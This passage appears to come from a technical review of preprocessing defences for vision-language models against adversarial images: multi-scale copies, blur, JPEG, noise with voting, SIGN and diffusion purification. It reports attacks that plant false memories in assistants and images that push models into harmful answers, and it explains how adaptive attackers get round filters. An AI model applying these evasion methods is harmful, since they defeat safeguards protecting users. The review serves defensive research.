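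The team also tested two ways of enlarging a small image. Padding surrounds it with blank pixels, which gives the model more tokens but no more information. Super-resolution uses a network, here the diffusion-based DiffIR, to draw a larger version with plausible detail. The starting scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL, so the last column uses that model's results on real images of the larger size:

| Enlargement | Small image as it was | Padded | Super-resolution | Real image of the larger size |
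|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 to 448 pixels | 44.5% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% |
| 224 to 896 pixels | 44.5% | 43.8% | 47.8% | 59.8% |
| 448 to 896 pixels | 53.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 59.8% |

Super-resolution helped each time but recovered only a fifth to two fifths of the missing accuracy. When it enlarged images from 448 to 896 pixels, it beat blank padding by half a percentage point (six of 1,200 questions), so most of the gain there may come from the extra tokens rather than the redrawn detail. The redrawn detail seems to matter more when starting from 224 pixels, where padding did almost nothing.

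Too much padding did harm. Extending the 448-pixel images to 1,344 pixels lowered accuracy to 52.5%, slightly below the starting score.

The experiment lacks a comparison with ordinary enlargement, which spreads the same content over more tokens without adding new detail. The outcome of that comparison is uncertain, since ordinary enlargement did great harm in tests by Saxena and colleagues.

### When the copies disagree

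If all the copies are in one prompt, the model settles any conflict between them itself. This takes only one call, but the answer doesn't show which copy it came from.

A majority vote over separate calls suits copies that are about equally likely to show the answer, such as copies that differ only in random noise. It suits copies at different resolutions poorly, because some are much more likely to show the answer than others. In the IlluChar test, a majority of three out of four on a large character would need a correct answer from either the original or the mild copy. The original alone was right about 1% of the time, and the mild copy, shown with the original, was right 15% of the time. If separate calls gave similar scores, the vote would succeed on at most about one large character in six, although the strong copy reveals three in four.

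On documents, voting can go wrong in the opposite direction. If a receipt shows 12.5 and three smaller copies have lost the decimal point, the incorrect reading of 125 wins by three votes to one.

A more lenient rule counts an image as correct if the model answers correctly on any copy. Chen and Soydaner used this rule on HC-Bench with seven versions of each image, including blurred, contrast-enhanced and edge-only ones, and Qwen2-VL-2B scored 98.2%. Someone without the answer key wouldn't know which of the seven answers was right. The model's accuracy on the original images was 17%, and seven independent attempts at that accuracy would produce at least one right answer 73% of the time.

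The rule makes more sense for moderation, where a system could flag an image if any version shows a banned word. But using more versions increases false alarms. If each version triggers a false alarm on 2% of harmless images, independently of the others, a system using seven versions would flag about 13% of harmless images.

The main system in *Now You See the Hate* learns how much weight to give each version of the image. It uses CLIP instead of a full vision-language model, and compares each version with the same version of every known hateful word or symbol. For each image, a small network sets the weights αₖ, and the score for known word or symbol j is proportional to Σ αₖ sⱼₖ, where sⱼₖ is the similarity in version k. A separate part of the network classifies the content as harmful or not.

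The system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless images) of 93.2% on a set of hidden slurs, symbols and harmless digits. A version trained only on the original images reached 79.5%, and fixed filters reached about 60% at most. The system needs a list of messages to look for, and it does worse on families of symbols it wasn't trained on.

Without training data, the question is the best guide to which copy's answer to trust. For numbers, small print and thin lines, the answer from the largest copy should be preferred even if every smaller copy produces a different one. An answer that only a small copy produces can still be evidence of a hidden shape, but a person should check it.

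### Clean images

Keeping the original in the prompt protects accuracy on ordinary questions. Tu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on three general benchmarks:

| Images sent | SimpleVQA | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 47.5% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Original and three copies | 46.5% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Three copies only | 5.0% | 25.5% | 44.0% |

The copies alone were nearly useless. Even the least altered copy loses strokes narrower than 20 pixels, which includes almost all printed text. When the model also saw the original, the average loss was 1 point. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per benchmark, so the 3-point loss on MMStar would be only six questions.

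If the average loss of about 1 point is real, the break-even rule favours using SMSP on every image when more than 1 in 72 (about 1.4%) has a hidden message, because SMSP gained 71 points on hidden characters. If only one image in a thousand had a hidden message, overall accuracy would gain 0.07 points and lose about 1, while the input tokens would nearly quadruple. An ordinary assistant would do better to send the copies only when a user asks about something hidden. A moderation service can't rely on users to ask, but it might accept the loss in accuracy to catch more hateful messages.

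## Smoothing filters against adversarial perturbations

An attacker who knows which filter is in use can design a perturbation to withstand it, so a filter's test result means little unless readers know whether the attack accounted for the filter. Most published tests of vision-language models use attacks that do not.

### Why averaging can weaken an attack

An adversarial perturbation often looks like fine static, because the attacker chooses the direction of change separately for every value in the image. Averaging removes fine patterns well. If an attacker raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 steps out of 255 in a chessboard pattern, the 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel gives the raised and lowered pixels the same total weight, so the pattern disappears. If the signs are random, about 3 steps remain. But if the attacker raises an entire 8 by 8 block of pixels by 8 steps, the full 8 steps remain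 everywhere except along the block's edges.

JPEG compression also removes fine patterns. It describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, usually more coarsely for finer waves. At quality 25, the standard table for brightness rounds the broadest waves to multiples of 22 or 24 and the finest one to a multiple of 198. A pattern that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 8 brightness levels gives every wave a strength of about 8. On a plain background, rounding therefore removes all of the fine part of the pattern and most of the coarse part.

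A median filter is suited to countering attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, because it removes the isolated specks they leave. In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing, a defence for image classifiers that includes median smoothing. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the method compares the classifier's predictions before and after operations that take little compute, such as smoothing or reducing the number of brightness levels. A large difference suggests an attack. Because the filter is used here for detection, the smoothed image need not be good enough to replace the original.

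The same check would raise false alarms with a vision-language model. If a median filter erases a decimal point on a receipt, the model's answer changes even though nobody has attacked the image.

### Blur and JPEG before an assistant's memory

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) contains the clearest test on a vision-language model. It examines AI assistants that keep a long-term memory of the images a user shares and captions written by a vision-language model. If a perturbation makes a caption false, the error can affect answers weeks later.

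The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255, twice the usual bound, and computed the perturbations using publicly available vision encoders, without access to the target system. Bouzidi and colleagues tested five defences on four memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant later repeated the false claim.

| Defence | Where it acts | Mean attack success |
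|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.9% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 4 | Image, before captioning | 15.6% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | Image, before captioning | 18.8% |
| Language model reviews the caption | Caption, before storage | 35.9% |
| Word-similarity check on the caption | Caption, before storage | 32.8% |
| Similarity threshold | Stored entry, at retrieval | 31.2% |

The language model that reviewed captions prevented nothing, because a false caption is as fluent as a true one and the reviewer had no image to compare it with. Blurring seems to have worked by making the captions more accurate, since it hardly changed how often the assistants retrieved the attacked entries.

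The test seems to have used only 16 questions per memory system, since every success rate for a single system is a multiple of one sixteenth. If so, the attack succeeded 23 times out of 64 without a defence, 10 times with blur and 12 times with JPEG. The improvement over no defence is more convincing than the two-answer difference between blur and JPEG, because both filters lowered attack success on all four systems, although the systems probably shared the same questions.

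Bouzidi and colleagues report a negligible effect on F1, which measures how well the assistant's ordinary answers match the reference answers. This result is weak evidence about fine detail, because only about a third of the conversation turns contain an image and the text alone is enough to answer many of the questions.

A blur of radius 4 is strong. Pillow, a common Python image library, defines the radius as the Gaussian's standard deviation. If the team used the same convention, strokes five pixels wide with equal gaps keep only 4% of their contrast, and ten-pixel strokes keep 45%. One kind of false memory in the test concerned allergies, and a blur that could stop such an attack could also make the ingredients on a photographed food label unreadable.

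The break-even attack rate depends heavily on the missing clean score. Suppose the blur lowers that score by 1 point, and each prevented false memory counts as one more right answer, a gain of about 20 points on attacked images. The blur is then worth using on every image if at least 5% of them are attacked. If a false memory does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. With that same weighting but a clean loss of 5 points, it would be about 2.4%, far above the attack rate most personal assistants are likely to face.

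### Noise followed by bilateral filters

Stalder and colleagues use a preprocessor that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value, then applies a bilateral filter ten times. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 out of 255, almost six times the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. They train the image classifier with this preprocessor and keep using it after training.

These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Bilateral filtering alone lowered clean accuracy on it. The attacker has full access to the classifier and a perturbation bound of about 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that averages its calculations over the random noise.

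| Preprocessing | Clean | Standard attack | Attack that averages over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Bilateral filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 bilateral passes | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |

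The filter and JPEG did almost nothing on their own. Noise alone gained about 25 points against the standard attack, and noise followed by filtering gained 36, about 10 more than the sum of the separate gains. The combination also exceeded the sum on three of the study's other four attacks.

Stalder and colleagues explain this geometrically. They treat slightly altered versions of a photograph as points around the original, with some regions where the classifier makes a mistake. Random noise will probably move the image out of a thin region, but it is less useful against a thick one, because the image can move some way and still be inside. A good filter moves the image back towards the original, which defeats thick regions near the limit of how much the attacker can change the image, but not a thin region close to the original. To defeat both noise and filter, the attacker needs a region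 that is thick and close to the original, and a classifier should have fewer of those.

The argument assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged, and Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that no real filter does. The filter probably also helps in a simpler way, by removing some of the added noise so that the classifier gets a clearer image than it would without filtering.

In a comparison of single preprocessing methods, including Gaussian and median filters, adding noise did best against a one-step attack. Repeated bilateral filtering came second against weak attacks, but accuracy with the median filter fell more gradually as the attacks grew stronger.

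Combining the bilateral filter with noise no longer beat noise alone on ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. With a tighter bound of about 4/255, accuracy under the standard attack was 10.9% without preprocessing, 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with both. The filter alone lowered clean accuracy only from 87.9% to 86.7%.

This bilateral filter acted mostly like an ordinary smoothing filter, so the result is better evidence for ordinary smoothing than for bilateral filtering. Its brightness scale was 10 in the first pass and 0.5 in the others, and the pixel values appear to run from 0 to 1. The first pass would therefore average even a black pixel and a white one almost equally.

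Vision-language models may benefit less because, unlike these classifiers, they were not trained with the preprocessor. The noise is between the level that made no measurable difference to GLM-5.3 and the higher level that lowered its accuracy, and it could do more harm to small print. The classifiers were also convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Stalder and colleagues leave vision transformers, the usual encoders in vision-language models, to future work.

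### Several altered copies

Noise can also protect a model that was not trained on noisy images, if the model answers several times. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to nine copies of each image, then gave the model these copies and the original in separate calls. A small language model turned the ten answers into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into two groups. SmoothGuard then returned the answer nearest the centre of the larger group.

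The test used harmful requests in seven categories, each paired with an image computed to make the model comply. The attack success rate, averaged over the categories, fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL gave only about 22 harmful answers out of 833 without the defence and 10 with it, so there were few for the defence to prevent.

Su and colleagues do not report how often the models complied with the same requests when the image was harmless. LLaVA-1.5 may answer some of these requests without any attack, so the remaining 23.5% could include requests where the defence had fully removed the perturbation's effect.

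Voting helps only if the noise already defeats the attack on most copies. Suppose the original image always produces a harmful answer and each noisy copy does so 30% of the time, independently of the others. Harmful answers are then in the majority about 10% of the time. If each copy instead produces a harmful answer 60% of the time, they are in the majority 73% of the time, so voting does worse than a single noisy copy.

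The defence appears to do little harm to performance on unattacked images. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, Qwen improved slightly and LLaVA declined modestly. Scores for longer answers hardly changed. However, neither test focuses on fine detail. The larger drawback is the extra computation, since ten calls with the example photograph would use 15,640 image tokens on Claude's standard setting, compared with 1,564 for one call.

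*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) compares altered copies of an image with each other instead of taking a vote among them. It separates the foreground from the background, divides the image into regions that strongly or weakly affect a neural network's output, and extracts any written text. GPT-4o describes the altered images, and the protected model then receives these descriptions with the original request and instructions to look for inconsistencies or harmful intent.

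DefenSee reduced attack success on MiniGPT-4 to below 1.7%, but the test images were generated pictures of harmful subjects, typed phrases, or both. The result is not evidence about small pixel changes, because recognising a written instruction is a different task from removing a hidden perturbation. GPT-4o's descriptions may also account for much of the improvement, since GPT-4o is much stronger than MiniGPT-4.

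Wang and colleagues say that DefenSee preserves performance on harmless questions better than earlier defences. To save time and avoid needless refusals, it runs only if a request resembles known harmful examples or is too unlike known harmless ones. The CLIP encoder measures the resemblance. Bouzidi and colleagues computed their perturbations on encoders of the CLIP family, so an attacker might be able to make a harmful image resemble a harmless one closely enough that DefenSee does not run.

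### Changing only suspicious pixels

A filter could damage an image less if it left most of the pixels unchanged. *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGN, a method that changes only 0.5% of the pixels.

SIGN gives each pixel u the score

q(u) = λP(u) + (1 − λ)A(u).

A(u) is the difference between the pixel and the median of its neighbourhood, averaged over the three colours. P(u) measures how strongly the vision encoder usually responds to that position, whatever the image shows. The number λ sets the balance between the two. SIGN selects the highest-scoring pixels, limiting how many may lie close together, and replaces each with the average of its unselected neighbours.

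SIGN stopped more than 87% of attacks on average across six older open models. In one setting, 30% of attacks failed without any defence and 86% failed with SIGN. SIGN took 0.16 seconds to build the cleaned image, compared with 0.06 seconds for a median filter.

Zhang and colleagues report much weaker protection from the median filter, but they may not have tested an ordinary one. They limited another denoiser to 0.5% of the pixels and say that they matched the number of changed pixels wherever possible. If they also restricted the median filter this way, their result is weak evidence about filtering a whole image.

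The clean losses were tiny:

| Model | Original | SIGN | Masking 18.75% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| LLaVA-13B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96.0% |

The scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 images and that SIGN's largest loss was one image. But the images came from datasets of objects, places, pets and faces, where single pixels rarely matter.

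Documents could be a serious problem for SIGN. A one-pixel decimal point of value 0 on paper of value 200 differs from its local median by 200. On plain paper, a perturbation bounded by 8/255 can make a pixel differ from its neighbours by at most 16. Unless the position score outweighs this difference, SIGN will select the decimal point before the attacker's pixels and replace it with the paper's value. The limit on neighbouring changes would protect a thick letter but not a single dot. Zhang and colleagues did not test SIGN on text.

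It is also surprising that SIGN works so well, because it leaves 99.5% of the attacked image's pixels unchanged. The attacks in the test may have depended on such a precise combination of pixel values that almost any disturbance in the right places broke them. An attacker who optimised against small random changes could probably produce a more robust perturbation.

### Refusals and empty answers

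A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the model less useful. SIGN's evaluation counted a defence as successful if the model did not produce harmful content, endless repetition or the attacker's chosen label, depending on the attack. An answer that was wrong in some other way still counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues observed that some competing defences, which cover or alter larger areas, led to garbled text or no response.

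Strong blur can have a similar effect on ordinary images. When Shin and colleagues blurred charts this way, GPT-4o's output included complaints about image quality. In a security test, such a reply would count as a successful defence, even if an innocent user would get the same reply.

Blur could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If a photograph shows something dangerous and the accompanying text is only "Explain how to do this", the model has to recognise what is in the photograph to identify the request as harmful. With a blurred photograph, the request may seem vague but harmless. An evaluation therefore needs to measure refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless requests, with and without the filter.

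### When the attacker knows about the filter

A Gaussian filter is easy to include in an attack. If g is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the filtered image, and K is the filter's kernel, then the gradient with respect to the original image is K ∗ g, so the attacker only has to apply the same blur to g.

Suppose that, in a row of pixels, raising a pixel by one step moves the model's score towards the attacker's answer by 4 units at even positions and away from it by 2 units at odd ones. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 steps, the best attack raises the even pixels and lowers the odd ones by the full 8, for an average effect of 8 × (4 + 2) / 2 = 24 units per pixel. A filter with weights (1 2 1)/4 removes this alternating pattern, reducing the effect to 0.

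An attacker who knows about the filter can find each original pixel's effect by blurring the filtered pixels' effects, which are 4 at even positions and −2 at odd positions. With filter weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, this gives (−2 + 2 × 4 − 2)/4 = 1 at an even position and (4 − 2 × 2 + 4)/4 = 1 at an odd position. Because the effects are equal, the attacker raises every pixel by 8 steps. The filter doesn't alter this uniform change, so the effect is 8 units per pixel.

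The filter appears to remove the perturbation's entire effect when the attacker ignores the filter, but it removes only two thirds when the attacker accounts for it. The part that remains after filtering is a broad change with the same form as ordinary shading, so a filter strong enough to remove it would also remove much of the picture.

Median filters, JPEG rounding and random noise make the gradient harder to compute or less reliable. This can cause an attack to fail even though a harmful perturbation exists, a problem known as gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers can often get around it by replacing a step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and by averaging over many random draws when the defence uses noise.

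Stalder and colleagues found that accuracy with noise and ten filter passes roughly halved when the attack averaged over random draws. The attack used only two draws per step, but it also took 50 steps instead of 10. More draws might lower accuracy further.

The paper's claim to a record also fails when the attack averages over the preprocessor's random noise. Stalder and colleagues added the preprocessor to classifiers trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Their largest classifier reached 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, compared with 73.7% for the previous best. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over noise, it reached 73.0%. The previous best has no random preprocessor, so 73.7% is still the fair figure for it.

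They also designed an attack for their preprocessor. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients on images that have passed only through the bilateral filter, treating these images as the preprocessor's average output. But a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, so filtering a noise-free image doesn't give the average of many filtered noisy ones, though it would with a Gaussian filter. On the larger photographs, this attack was slightly weaker than the standard one against every version of the classifier, including the undefended one, so withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness.

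Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SIGN has not been thoroughly tested in this way. SIGN replaces different pixels in each image, which they argue gives an attacker no fixed pattern to work against. But it chooses those pixels by a fixed rule, so an attacker with a copy of the same open model could compute the map of encoder responses and predict which pixels SIGN will replace. The map is easy to estimate, since ten unlabelled images were enough for SIGN to stop 84% of attacks in one setting.

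Jain and colleagues conclude that preprocessing usually gives only partial protection against adaptive attackers and does little against attacks that do not rely on fragile pixel noise. An instruction written in large letters across an image will remain readable after any blur that leaves other objects of the same size recognisable. Bouzidi and colleagues warn that Gaussian blur and JPEG may fail against newer, stealthier perturbations.

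Partial protection can still be useful. In the row of pixels, the adaptive attacker would need a bound of 24 steps instead of 8 to regain the original effect, and a broad change of 24 steps is easier to notice. Averaging over 20 random draws makes each step of an attack take about 20 times as much computation. The preprocessor also raised one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack from 64.4% to 70.9%, even when the attack averaged over noise, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. That gain required training with the preprocessor, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

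How much the extra effort matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to plant one false memory in a particular person's assistant may be willing to spend days on a single image. But misleading many assistants with an image posted online requires one perturbation that survives all their filters and resizing rules, and the attacker usually doesn't know what those are.

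## Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image to mask any adversarial perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2022.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The procedure has four steps:

1. Resize the image to the size the diffusion model was trained on, often 256 by 256 pixels, or cut it into tiles of that size.
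2. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen timestep.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from that timestep, removing a little noise at each step.
4. Give the resulting image to the vision-language model.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, write the second step as

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε,

where x is the attacked image and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each pixel value. The number α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as the timestep increases. With their noise schedule it equals exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), where t runs from 0 to 1 and t = 0.05 corresponds to timestep 50 out of 1,000. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, so the noise can be converted into brightness steps on the original image:

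| Timestep | Factor applied to the image, √α | Noise relative to the image, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 43 |
| 150 | 0.89 | 66 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 435 |

At timestep 50, the noise is almost three times as large as the biggest change an 8/255 attack can make, and slightly larger than the 20 brightness levels that separate a pencil line from the paper. At timestep 500, it is far larger than the 160 levels between dark ink and paper. The diffusion model can recover a mark that covers many pixels, because the noise differs from pixel to pixel. Small or faint marks leave less information, and the model fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training images.

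A later timestep therefore removes more of both the perturbation and the content. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes one attempt to ease this trade-off by guiding the reverse process with the attacked image, so that the result stays close to it.

Fu and colleagues prove that adding enough noise restores the right classification, provided the classifier would recognise noisy copies of the clean image. The proof gives little assurance at the timesteps people use. Suppose a perturbation changes every value in a 224 by 224 image by 2 intensity levels, and the classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies of the clean image. Their formula then requires a timestep of about 450, while DiffPure's published setting for this kind of attack is 75.

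### Random noise weakens safety behaviour

Noise left in the image can itself do harm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, gave several models an image together with each of 1,200 text prompts chosen because they tend to draw out toxic language. They counted a response as a successful attack if an automatic classifier gave it any toxicity score above 0.5. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 steps raised this rate for all seven models, although nobody had optimised the noise:

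| Model | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Ivy-VL-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4% | 46.4% |

The smallest increases could be due to chance, but stronger noise (70 steps) raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate to 46.1% and Ivy-VL's to 42.0%. The same picture seems to have been used with every prompt, so the size of the effect may depend on that picture. The test also measures toxic wording rather than willingness to give dangerous instructions.

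### What purification leaves behind

Wang and colleagues argue that DiffPure at an early timestep doesn't fully remove a perturbation but turns it into something like Gaussian noise. To check this, they subtracted the clean image from the purified one and measured the kurtosis of the difference:

kurtosis = average of ((X − μ) / s)⁴,

where μ is the mean of the values X and s is their standard deviation. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3. An attack that pushes most values close to the limit in one direction or the other has a much lower one, because it produces no rare extremes.

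The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* gives figures for three attack strengths, averaged here over the three colour channels:

| | Attack of 16/255 | Attack of 32/255 | Attack of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purification | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Timestep 50 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Timestep 100 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Timestep 150 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Timestep 500 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |

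The researchers accepted values between 3 and 6 if the distribution also matched a Gaussian closely on a second measure. They recommend timesteps of 50 to 150, but the full range meets their standard only for the middle attack. A timestep of 150 doesn't meet it for the weakest attack, and 50 doesn't meet it for the strongest.

Kurtosis also ignores where the values are in the image, so rearranging the same differences into a smooth blotch or a letter would not change it. A comparison inside MiniGPT-4's vision encoder is better evidence. The purified image was closer to a clean image with the same amount of Gaussian noise than the attacked image was.

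MiniGPT-4's answers also fit the argument. Attacks of 16, 32 and 64 steps raised its rate of toxic responses to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. After purification at timestep 50, all three rates were about 45%, almost the same as with random noise. Purifying the randomly noisy image did not help, leaving the rate at 44.3%. However, Wang and colleagues do not report the rate for a purified clean image. Their pipeline shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels and enlarges it again, so the resizing could cause some of the remaining toxic responses.

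### Why DiffPure-VLM also retrains the model

Purification can leave noise in the image, so the full defence, DiffPure-VLM, combines DiffPure with a vision-language model fine-tuned to tolerate it. The defence therefore goes beyond preprocessing. Wang and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary instructions, adding noise to 70% of the training images. Training took about three hours on one A100 GPU.

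They also tested JailGuard, which masks, flips, blurs or resizes copies of the input and, like feature squeezing, looks for large differences between the model's answers. These are the rates of toxic responses under an attack of 32/255, with purification at timestep 50:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL2 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, clean image | 57.7% | 50.5% | 34.8% |
| Original model, attacked | 66.0% | 65.0% | 59.4% |
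| Original model, attacked and purified | 58.5% | 53.1% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, clean image | 43.6% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, attacked | 62.5% | 70.6% | 53.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, attacked, with JailGuard | 48.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Fine-tuned model, attacked and purified | 43.9% | 33.4% | 13.6% |

In this defence, purification brought most of the models close to their rate on clean images, and fine-tuning lowered the clean-image rate. Fine-tuning alone gave little protection against the attack, and InternVL2's rate under attack was higher after fine-tuning.

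It is less clear whether training on noise was essential. InternVL2 fine-tuned on VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, reached 35.7% after purification, close to the 33.4% of the full pipeline. But fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image questions, from 59.9 to 42.9, while the new training lowered it only to 56.2. Wang and colleagues did not separate the effect of the added noise from that of the new examples.

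On the same test, using images that did not go through DiffPure, fine-tuning lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 33.0 to 30.3 and raised MiniGPT-4's from 26.7 to 26.9. The complete pipeline has no published score on ordinary questions, so its break-even threshold is unknown.

On a LLaVA model trained with VLGuard, JailGuard (52.1%) did almost as well as purification (51.1%). The gap widened to 5 points on the noise-trained model, which suits purified images better. JailGuard also needs several answers for every question.

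### CoDefend, a purifier trained on attacks

In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images, whereas DiffPure's model was never trained on attacked images. They started from InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, and instructed it to remove adversarial noise while preserving the original details. A separate language model adds a protective phrase to the start of the user's question.

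In the first test, the purifier had trained on other images altered by the same attacks. Under one attack, BLIP-2 answered 31% of questions correctly with no defence, 47% with DiffPure, 62.5% with the new purifier and 66% with both the purifier and the phrase. This full method beat DiffPure in six of seven combinations of model and attack and tied in the seventh. But the percentages imply that each combination was tested on only 18 to 32 questions, so adding the phrase gained BLIP-2 just one more correct answer.

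In the second test, the purifier had trained on one attack and faced three others. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

| Model and unseen attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend's purifier | Purifier and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50.4% | 44.5% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| BLIP, Transfer | 53.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% |
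| BLIP-2, Transfer | 37.1% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, Transfer | 66.9% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The purifier helped in every row, though only slightly in two. The phrase made BLIP worse under all three attacks, and under BSA the full method did worse than no defence. This contradicts the paper's claim that prompt optimisation improves resistance to unseen attacks.

These differences do not appear in the success rate of targeted attacks, which every purifier, including DiffPure, reduced to 0%, even when fewer than half the answers were correct.

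CoDefend's purifier harmed LLaVA-1.5's captions of clean images less than DiffPure did. A score for how well the captions matched the intended meaning fell from 95.1 to 91.0 with CoDefend's purifier and to 79.5 with DiffPure. However, captions rarely depend on small text in an image, and Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy on questions about clean images.

### Small text, faces and running time

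Fu and colleagues tested small text directly, using 500 questions about writing in photographs (TextVQA) and 500 general questions (VQAv2). Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and stops when the vision encoder's output hardly changes from one step to the next. They compared it with DiffPure and with JPEG-DL, a trainable version of JPEG compression. The model was LLaVA-1.5 and the attack, of 4/255, did not account for any defence. The break-even figures apply the rule for an always-on filter to these scores:

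| Preprocessing | Text, clean | Text, attacked | Break-even | General, clean | General, attacked | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | | 74.5% | 0.0% | |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6% | 21.1% | 11% | 68.8% | 45.8% | 11% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 42% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 10% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 23% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 6% |

On text, DiffPure would be worth running on every image only if more than two in five images were attacked. JPEG-DL gave nearly the same protection on text and did far less damage.

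Much of the damage to text in images comes from resizing. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B. One of them, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the parts of the image that attract the most attention. When they shrank the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels first, the TextVQA score fell by 35.7 points. Working on overlapping tiles at full size reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

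That smaller figure depends on a vote over 20 purified copies. Single copies lost about 11 points on average. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Divide-and-Conquer lost about 26 points even at full size, so avoiding the resize doesn't always protect the text.

Leaving the text unpurified avoids the loss of accuracy but leaves the image open to attacks on the letters. Another purifier reduced accuracy about as much when it processed only the tiles containing the text needed for the answer as when it processed the whole image, and processing only the other tiles did not measurably reduce accuracy. But an attack confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for an attack on an equal area elsewhere.

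Evidence on faces comes from image generators rather than vision-language models. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) examined perturbations that people add to their photographs to stop a generator from learning their likeness. Pictures generated after diffusion purification usually matched the person's identity better than those generated after simple filtering, but they matched it less well than pictures generated from clean photographs. Some purifiers invented content or left severe artefacts. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adds that developers can easily overlook changes to detail when they tune a purifier only for classification accuracy.

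Purification is also slow compared with a simple filter. In tests by Fu and colleagues, DiffPure took about 2.3 seconds per image and DiffCAP about 1.1. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Divide-and-Conquer took 1.4 seconds to purify one copy of a TextVQA photograph with four steps and 64 seconds with the original 200. The median filter in the SIGN comparison took 0.06 seconds. The hardware and images differed, but purifying one copy in four steps took roughly 20 times as long as median filtering, and the 20-copy vote needs 28 seconds of purification before the model answers.

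### Purifiers under adaptive attack

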